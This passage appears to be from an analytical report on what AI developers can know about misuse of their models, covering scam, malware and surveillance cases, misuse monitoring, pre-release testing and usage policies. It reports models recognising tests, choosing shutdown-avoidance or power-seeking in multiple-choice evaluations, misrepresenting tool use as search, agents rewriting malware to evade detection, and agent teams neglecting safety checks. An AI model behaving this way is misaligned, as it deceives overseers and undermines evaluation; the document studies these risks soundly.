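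Fraud had no separate entry on the 2023 list, although OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help with phishing. In one scam OpenAI reported in 2026, a group probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men, and staff then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The group also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end. One of the accounts belonged to an API customer, so the scammers were both downstream developer and deployer.

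People have used the models to make malware, as expected. OpenAI banned accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, which were using ChatGPT to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

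OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that GPT-4 was poor at turning known software flaws into working attacks, but hackers can now do much more with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude to automate much of its work. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. OpenAI's testers may have been right about GPT-4, but a forecast based on what one model can do goes out of date when a better model arrives.

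OpenAI warned in 2023 that people might combine GPT-4 with outside data to identify private individuals. People with links to the governments of Mali, China and Iran have since used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). One consultant built a data-collection system for Mali's national security authorities. Anthropic disclosed these cases on the same day it published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tests how well models can locate people from fragments of information.

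Weapons are harder to judge. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could save several hours for someone researching nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it for that. Anthropic has since blocked what may have been attempts to develop biological weapons. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company could not always be sure of users' intentions, because people with bad intentions can present their questions as ordinary biology and keep what Anthropic calls "plausible deniability".

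OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 would give advice on self-harm, and the examples it published are single requests, which the released version refused. Garcia's lawsuit over Character.AI alleges a different kind of danger, an attachment to a chatbot that developed over months of conversation. Testers who send one alarming question at a time could easily miss it. Google's staff had identified the general problem, if Garcia's account of their warnings is right.

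The table sets these forecasts against later events. Its last column gives the most specific level at which the forecast was right.

| Result | Risk | What developers expected | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and seen | Covert influence | Misleading articles, posts and emails | Six campaigns in OpenAI's two 2026 reports, several with tiny audiences | Application |
| Predicted and seen | Malware | Malicious code written with Codex | Use by criminals and spies, with growing automation | Application |
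| Predicted and seen | Tracking people | Identification of private individuals | Surveillance by people with links to three governments | Kind |
| Predicted and seen, if the claims in the lawsuit are true | Attachment to chatbots | Users reading too much into a model's words | A boy's suicide after months of conversations | Kind |
| Predicted but little seen | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Quicker research for people without training | Possible attempts at biological misuse, which Anthropic blocked | Kind |
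| Predicted but little seen | Unfair decisions about jobs and other opportunities | A need for careful tests across groups | No case in OpenAI's two 2026 reports | Kind |
| Seen but missed or underrated | Medical spam and racist role-play | Less prominent than disinformation | Enough cases by 2022 for OpenAI to change its defences | Unclear |
| Seen but not on the 2023 list | Romance scams and fake law firms | Help with phishing | Two networks that OpenAI banned | Kind |
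| Seen but not on the 2023 list | Distillation, or training another model on a model's answers without permission | No entry | One of seven areas of misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 | None |

Developers predicted kinds of misuse reasonably well and applications less well, and none of these forecasts named a particular act. But broad categories are easy to get right. OpenAI's 2023 list included "harmful content", which could cover almost anything that went wrong. OpenAI also gave no probabilities or expected numbers of cases, so nobody can score the list properly. It could have tested and learned from a more specific prediction, such as that fraud would account for at least a fifth of the accounts it banned the following year.

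### What misuse reports leave out

Misuse reports include only cases that someone detected and chose to publish. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers can learn from these reports that romance scams happen, but not whether they are more common than malware.

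The companies are also often unsure about the cases they do report. OpenAI learned about the Indonesian dating scam mainly from what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It also could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails that ChatGPT drafted for the fake consulting firm.

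Outsiders can help show how much a developer misses. OpenAI began investigating one Russian campaign in Africa only after a lead from Meta. The overlap between what a developer finds and what outsiders find can also be used to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose a developer finds 40 spam operations in a year, outside researchers separately find ten, and four are on both lists. The developer has caught 40 per cent of the operations the outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous ones.

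Legal violations can be missing from these reports for the simpler reason that developers look for breaches of their own rules, which are not the same as breaches of law. A private racist role-play may break OpenAI's rules without breaking any law. The clinics' use of the résumé screener might be illegal but look like ordinary office work. Nobody at the clinics is using a false name or trying to deceive the model, so a team trained to find spies and fraudsters would have no reason to look at them.

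OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 had a similar gap. They concentrated on stereotypes and demeaning descriptions, although OpenAI wrote in 2023 that anyone using the model to help allocate jobs or other opportunities should carefully check how it performs for different groups. The absence of hiring cases from OpenAI's misuse reports is therefore very weak evidence that employers are using its models lawfully.

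### What developers can learn from traffic

Developers that run their own models can search the traffic for misuse, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. By 2022 OpenAI had built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It still found single answers hard to classify reliably, partly because whether a text is harmful can depend on the setting.

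Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 10 million monthly requests break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 900 bad requests and 99,990 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

Looking at whole accounts works much better. If ten accounts sent all the bad requests, each would have about 90 flags per 100 bad requests, while an honest account would have about one per 100 requests. Investigators can then read the worst accounts in full. This method fails when each request looks innocent or when the wrongdoer spreads requests over many accounts.

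Developers can also study ordinary use, which they must do to estimate w. One method is to have a language model write a short description of each conversation, such as "Scores a résumé against a job advertisement", leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar descriptions, and uses these numbers to group the descriptions. The model gives each group a title, and the developer's staff see the titles and totals without reading anyone's messages. To protect privacy further, they can discard groups that contain very few customers.

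With this method, a developer could discover that employers were using its model to score applicants, even if it had never thought of that use. But the method can miss rare uses. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a dangerous activity, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no example about 90 per cent of the time. Discarding small groups makes this worse, because those groups are likely to contain the unusual uses that a developer failed to predict.

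OpenAI learned from its early customers that people were using GPT-3 for copywriting and summaries, and also to draw conclusions from large amounts of written feedback, which had not been practical before. But it wrote that its internal studies of the wider effects had "often raised more questions than answers". It knew much more about what customers asked for than about what happened afterwards. (How much of this information companies share with the public is a separate matter.)

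### The AkiraBot spam campaign

A developer can have all the relevant traffic and still not notice a large operation. In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne revealed that spammers had used OpenAI's API to advertise to small businesses through website contact forms and chat windows. The spammers were selling services that supposedly improve a site's search ranking.

According to SentinelOne's *AkiraBot*, the program copied the text of a target's website and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a template for a sales message. The prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that "generates marketing messages". The model returned a message that mentioned the target's name and line of business. The program then got past the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors and posted the message. Because every message was different, spam filters that look for repeated text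 were less likely to catch them.

The bot targeted more than 420,000 websites and posted spam on at least 80,000 of them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says it did so in four months without being noticed. Those four months seem to run from September 2024, the date of the oldest files SentinelOne found, to January 2025, the date of the logs that recorded the 80,000 successes. Other files were more recent, so the spammers may have used OpenAI's service for about seven months before The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) and others reported on it. OpenAI disabled the spammers' access after SentinelOne contacted the company.

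OpenAI had known since at least 2022 that people would use its models for spam, but it failed to spot these particular spammers. A request to write a friendly sales message about a flower shop is unremarkable, and thousands of honest marketing firms send similar ones. If each successful message took one request, the spammers needed fewer than 700 requests a day, a tiny number for a company of OpenAI's size.

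OpenAI could still have found a pattern, because every version of the bot used one of the same two API keys, the codes that identify a customer to OpenAI. The requests made with each key would have repeated the same instructions with a different website attached. A large advertising agency might produce the same pattern, so OpenAI could not have banned the customer on that basis alone, but it could have asked who was sending the messages and whether the recipients had agreed to receive them.

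### Use that the developer cannot see

When people run a model from downloaded weights, its developer has no traffic to examine. OpenAI learned by luck about one operation that used such weights. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

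The user's other documents described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local computers. OpenAI discovered the work only because someone involved wanted help with their writing. ChatGPT's refusal may have kept OpenAI's product out of the campaign, but apparently didn't stop it. If each developer counted only the misuse of its own model, a campaign's move to another developer's model would look like a success for the first developer.

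A developer may also be unable to see requests when a cloud company resells its model, and some contracts forbid the developer to store what a customer sends. An automated filter can still check each request, but nobody can review the request later. If the spammers behind AkiraBot had used OpenAI's model under such a contract, OpenAI could have closed their account when researchers reported them, but it could not have searched their old requests to find out what else they had done.

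A developer with complete records can still be wrong about who is using its model. Anthropic found that a group of hackers had stolen an API key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's records would have linked the hackers' requests to a legitimate customer. Checking that customer's business carefully before granting access would not have helped.

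### Claude and the strike on Minab

Military secrecy can prevent a developer from learning almost anything about how its model is used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets.

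In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). He still thought the use had complied with Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

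The Next Web finds these statements hard to reconcile, since someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. Amodei may have meant that the military's procedures require human approval, which he could know without knowing what happened in a particular attack. But an officer could give that approval without examining the evidence for each target.

Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and critics fear that human approval becomes a formality at that speed. The pace alone does not prove that it did. At ten minutes per target, the reviews would take about 167 hours, which seven people could complete in a day, and officers may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. To judge whether the reviews were meaningful, an outsider would need to know how long they took and how often reviewers rejected a target, and Anthropic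 does not have access to that information.

Anthropic had told a federal appeals court much the same in April, during its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. It wrote that it has no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A government lawyer in a parallel case did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter the model on government systems, S&P Global reports. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because the Pentagon was arguing that the company might interfere with military operations. A company sued over a death would have a similar reason to say it could neither see nor stop what its customer did.

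### Unavoidable and chosen ignorance

A developer cannot learn everything about how its model is used, however hard it looks. It cannot know for certain what its customers intend, or see what they do after closing the software. It also cannot list uses that nobody has invented yet, though it can keep checking for them after release.

Much of the rest results from how developers choose to supply the model, such as by publishing the weights. A developer that sells through a reseller could require monthly totals for each type of use without asking for any customer's messages. Anthropic could not watch Claude inside a classified network, but it chose to supply the model on those terms. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on the classified cloud. Anthropic might have asked the Pentagon to report how often officers rejected the system's suggestions, although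 the Pentagon might well have refused.

A developer may have good reasons not to monitor how people use its models. Hospitals and law firms need to keep their patients' and clients' information confidential, and job applicants would probably not want an AI company to store their résumés for years. People who download a model can study it and use it without sending anyone their data. If a court or regulator treated every unmonitored use as suspicious, it would push developers towards monitoring all their users.

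Other gaps are harder to justify because developers could fill them easily. In 2022, OpenAI listed reviewing customers' intended uses as one of its methods for keeping track of its models. A developer could ask every business customer what its product does, who uses it and whether it affects decisions about jobs, credit, housing or health care. Dishonest customers would lie, but the résumé firm has no reason to. It could answer in a minute, and the developer would then know to send it any warning about employment gaps.

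## What testing before release can and cannot predict

A new model has no customers yet, so its developer has to use tests to estimate how often it will break the law or help someone else do so. The basic method is to write scenarios, run the model on them, grade its answers against a legal standard and multiply the failure rate by the number of similar requests the developer expects after release.

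Job advertisements make a simple example, because US law generally forbids employers to advertise a preference for young applicants. A developer could write 3,000 requests for advertisements, in some of which the employer hints that it wants someone young. Lawyers would write a marking guide, and people or another model would use it to grade the results. If six of the 3,000 advertisements were unlawful, the failure rate would be 0.2 per cent, and a recruitment agency that generated 10,000 a month could expect about 20 unlawful ones. (These figures are invented.)

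The developer could make this estimate without having heard of the agency, but its test requests would have to resemble the ones agencies send. If real employers hint at age more often than the invented employers in the test, the estimate will probably be too low.

### Tests built from laws and regulations

Developers can also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the EU's AI Act into technical requirements and assembles benchmarks to measure them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the suite has about 27 benchmarks and that none of 12 leading models complied fully.

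*COMPL-AI Framework* defines compliance through tests chosen to match its creators' reading of the Act. One robustness test checks whether a model can still answer yes-or-no questions after small changes to the wording. A model that fails may well be unreliable, but that result falls far short of a court finding that it breaches the Act. The paper also reports critical shortcomings in the benchmarks themselves, and suggests that developers might show better compliance if they gave regulators information they now keep private. A poor result may therefore reflect a weak test or undisclosed information as much as the model's behaviour.

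*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) covers 314 risks taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It was a response to gaps in earlier tests. In 21 of its 45 broader risk categories, three leading benchmarks together had at most one test per category. Since many of AIR-Bench's rules come from companies, a model can fail it by producing output that violates a company's policy but is legal.

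Scores on such benchmarks are also hard to convert into numbers of violations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8 per cent of AIR-Bench's requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose adjusting for how often people really make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

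The adjustment multiplies w by p, as in the earlier formula for total violations. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, 0.05 per cent of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14 per cent involved hate. The adjusted figures are about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference, although the two refusal rates look almost equally good. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones, which may be wrong if real users are less blunt.

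Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, so most would count a mildly insulting joke the same as a serious threat.

### What a clean result rules out

Even a model that passes every test may still fail after release. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

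(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.03 per cent, or 3,000 violations in 10 million requests. To bring the limit down to 100 violations, the developer would need 300,000 clean tests. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and the grading is perfect. If a developer makes 10,000 résumés by changing the names on 50 originals, it learns much less than it would from 10,000 independent résumés. If its grader misses half of all violations, the limit doubles to 6/n.

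Above all, the limit holds only for requests like those in the test. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers. They generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompts as well as the model, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Extremely long answers raise costs rather than legal problems, but an estimate of how often a model gives unlawful answers would depend on the prompts in the same way.

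### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near-failures in a small test to forecast failures among a much larger number of requests. The method has four steps.

1. Collect a sample of requests, perhaps 1,000. For each one, estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, either by asking many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
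2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, set S(ψ) to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 180 for the riskiest request in 10,000, and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

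Small probabilities also add up, as in the earlier example of 1,000 employers. If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among up to 90,000, and the total risk across up to 500,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86 per cent of cases when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. But across all their forecasts of the riskiest request, the average error on a logarithmic scale was about a factor of 50. With an error that large, a developer could forecast 20 violations and get 1,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low,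 which is more dangerous than being too high.

Another of their experiments is closer to the résumé firm's situation. They had Claude write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a bad action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. From a small sample of the instructions, they forecast how likely the model would be to choose the bad action under the worst instructions in a much larger set. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when none of the sampled instructions had made the bad action the more likely choice. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

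A developer might therefore be able to forecast the effect of the worst of thousands of customers' instructions without reading them all. But the developer would need a representative sample of those instructions. In this experiment, the sample and the larger set came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test unrepresentative samples.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by reusing conversations with earlier models. OpenAI removes identifying details from a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI then finalises its grading instructions, measures how often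 each known kind occurs, and uses these rates as its forecast. After release, it grades real conversations in the same way to see how accurate the forecast was.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content and lying to users about the use of tools. The median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

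Replaying was also better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests seven times. The sample is small, but seven is about the number expected by chance. OpenAI still reports results of this type, describing GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use. Such a comparison shows how the models handle difficult requests, but it may be a poor guide to how often either will fail.

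The method's forecasts have sometimes been far off. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to be able to fix. Replaying also predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better overall than assuming they would match the previous model's, although it did better on most of the rates that changed substantially.

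Realistic conversations also help because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of the material from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. If a model breaks rules less often when it recognises a test, traditional tests will underestimate violations.

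Replaying cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, or 50 times in 10 million. The limit is higher for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, because the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice only those that appeared at least ten times. With a sample of about 700,000, they could be confident of catching a new kind only if it occurred in about 0.003 per cent of replies, or nearly 290 times in 10 million.

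For legal risk, the biggest weakness is the choice of conversations. The main study excluded API and ChatGPT Enterprise traffic and any conversation with an attached file. It therefore covered people chatting with OpenAI's own product, but nothing that the résumé firm's software might have sent. A developer could ask some API customers for permission to replay their requests, but it would learn little about the customers who refused.

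The résumé firm could also use the method itself before switching to a new model, by running last month's résumés through both versions and counting how many applicants moved above or below seven. Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private data.

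### Repeated tries and new wording

Most tests send each request to the model once. But a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a different answer next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6 and 64 per cent, so a test with one try per question would have missed this difference between the models.

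Wording also affected the results. The researchers had another model rephrase the questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had a zero chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 14 per cent chance when asked for ways to "degrade" someone on the same basis. The best current models may refuse such questions far more reliably, so these percentages are weak evidence about them. But a developer that tries one wording once will still find it hard to know how far to trust the result.

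Random variation in the résumé screener's scores could decide who gets an interview. An applicant near the clinics' cut-off might score six on one run and seven on the next. The developer or the software firm could measure the variation by scoring each résumé 20 times, then advise customers to average several scores.

### When customers change the model or build a team

Angell and colleagues also show how easily someone with a model's weights can make it less safe. To find rare harmful answers faster, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, without further training. They collected answers from the unsafe version and counted each one more or less according to how likely the original was to write it. This let them estimate the original's failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They name fine-tuning and prompting as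 other ways to make a model unsafe.

A developer could use this technique to test its own model with fewer resources. But it made the models unsafe so easily that customers have another reason to retest any model they have changed.

Customers can also change the results by running several copies of an unmodified model as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single Claude agent and a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, would push the average to at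 least $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Software written by teams of agents generally caught fewer cases than software written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. With Sonnet 4.6, it was about one point lower. The models ranked differently on a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these gaps by testing single agents, or by testing teams on only one of the jobs.

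The gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis experiment seems to have arisen mainly because each agent in a team kept to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap here, but much less of it in the news experiment. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

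The experiments used only Claude models and goals that conflicted by design, so teams doing ordinary work may have smaller gaps. The failures were also not breaches of any particular law. Still, even without knowing what its customers are building, a developer can warn them that a team of agents may be less safe than a single agent and recommend putting one agent in charge of safety, but it cannot tell them how large the gap will be in their own product. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar problem in the AI Act, whose performance measures, such as accuracy and robustness, they consider a poor fit for agents.

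### Which violations each party can test for

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that an organisation take responsibility for assessing a risk when it has substantially better information about the risk, or more ability to act on it, than others in the supply chain. They also want developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and to track important risks that nobody can yet measure.

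By that principle, developers should do most of the testing when the model's answer contains nearly everything that makes it unlawful. They are less able to test for violations that depend on what a customer does with the answer.

| Possible violation | What the developer can test | What it needs to learn from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement that asks for young applicants | How often the model writes one, with and without hints from the employer | Where the advertisement will appear, and whether an exception applies |
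| Copying song lyrics | How often the model reproduces well-known lyrics | Whether the customer has a licence |
| Help with malware | How often the model writes working malicious code | Whether the user has permission to test the target's security |
| Hiring discrimination | Whether scores differ between groups with equal qualifications | The cut-off, the applicants and the needs of the job |
| Failure to give applicants a required notice | Almost nothing | Whether the employer sent it |

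Testing for hiring discrimination takes work from both the developer and the deployer. The developer can give the model pairs of résumés that are identical except for a gap in employment and check whether the scores differ. With 250 résumés from men and 250 from women, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size of the gap in the earlier four-fifths example. Finding a consistent bias can therefore take far fewer tests than ruling out a rare violation.

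The software firm can repeat the test with its own instructions, which might make the bias larger or smaller. Neither company can learn from invented résumés how many men and women the clinics turned away, but the clinics can find out if they keep records of their applicants and compare the results for men and women.

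## What developers disclose about intended use and actual use

A developer that finds a fault in its model still has to tell the businesses that could act on the information. Most of what developers publish for those businesses is rules for using the model. Developers publish far less about how customers actually use it, so outsiders have little to compare the rules with.

### The résumé screener under current policies

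Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their acceptable-use policies in November 2026. Both policies allow the software firm to build the résumé screener, but only under certain conditions.

Employment is one of 11 high-risk areas in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The area covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates. Before anyone acts on Claude's recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The user must also tell the applicant clearly that AI helped to produce the recommendation.

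The clinics break the first condition when they reject everyone below seven without reading the résumés, and they break the second if the rejection letter doesn't mention AI. Anthropic exempts the application of a fixed rule only where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. The cut-off doesn't qualify, because giving an applicant a mark out of ten is such a judgement. Anthropic also exempts internal analysis unless it is the final recommendation, but the software firm would find it hard to claim this exemption for its screener when the clinics act directly on the mark.

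Anthropic's policy covers the end users of products that contain Claude, so the clinics count as users even if they don't know that the screener contains it. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing the review condition, because its records would not show whether anyone at the clinics had read the résumé.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. The October 2025 version used the word "decisions" instead of "actions", so the software firm could have argued that its screener only produced a mark and did not decide anything. That argument is much weaker now, because the new definition of an action includes any step that materially affects a person's important interests. OpenAI does not require anyone to tell the applicant about the AI.

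OpenAI also bans evaluating people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", but doesn't define "personal traits". A hiring tool that counts an applicant's years of experience is probably allowed, but one that judges their enthusiasm from a covering letter may not be.

A firm that downloads a model may find no rule about hiring in its licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten requirements of the open-source definition. One forbids discriminating between fields of endeavour, so a licence that meets the definition cannot set special rules for recruitment. Many developers publish weights on other terms, though. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. These developers can attach a use policy, but its terms may be lost when someone modifies the model and passes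 it on.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Licence that meets the open-source definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a business use the model to rank applicants? | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions | Yes |
| Must a person review the result? | Yes, a qualified person with authority to change it | Yes | No rule specific to hiring |
| Must the applicant know about the AI? | Yes | Unmentioned | No rule specific to hiring |
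| Does the policy mention discrimination? | Yes, as a banned practice | Not by name, but it bans illicit activities | No rule specific to hiring |

Anthropic and OpenAI have each predicted that their models would be used in hiring tools and judged that use risky, so neither could plausibly tell a court that it had never thought of it. But neither company's policy explains how such tools go wrong. A manager at the clinics would learn that someone must review the marks, but not that the tool may give lower marks to applicants with gaps in their employment, so the reviewer would not know what to look for.

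Other clauses are even less specific, such as Anthropic's ban on violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction".

### How the rules have changed

Anthropic writes that it will update its policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks", and its treatment of business customers has changed at least twice. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied its high-risk requirements to specific uses that posed an elevated risk of harm. In August 2025, Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* that these requirements applied only when the model's output was "consumer-facing", not to dealings between businesses. A firm that sold a screener to clinics might have concluded that it was exempt, but an applicant might have replied that the output reached her as a rejection. The November 2026 policy has no such limit, so the firm could have been covered, then arguably exempt,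 then covered again without changing its software.

OpenAI used to know much more about what its customers were building, because they had to submit their applications for review. According to the changelog OpenAI publishes with its policies, its early rules dealt with particular applications. In February 2021, for example, the company clarified that it did not permit programs for generating tweets and Instagram posts.

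In October 2022, OpenAI began letting customers launch applications without waiting for approval if they complied with its policies, and moved to what it called an "outcomes-based approach". The following month, it stopped requiring customers to register their applications. It would instead look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

With registration, OpenAI would have known about the résumé screener before the first applicant used it. Monitoring can catch customers who lie about their purpose, which registration cannot, but it detects uses only after they have begun. OpenAI's monitoring also missed the AkiraBot spammers.

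OpenAI still requires prior approval for some customers, including businesses that give others direct access to its models and anyone using the models for law enforcement or national security. A business that only builds OpenAI's model into its own product does not need this approval. Reviewing every application would be slow and expensive for a company with so many customers, but OpenAI could bring back registration for sensitive uses only, such as hiring.

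### What the AI Act requires developers to pass on

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer to give businesses that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the types of system it can become part of, its acceptable-use policy and some information about its training data. The annex does not list the results of bias tests, which would be among the most useful information for the résumé firm.

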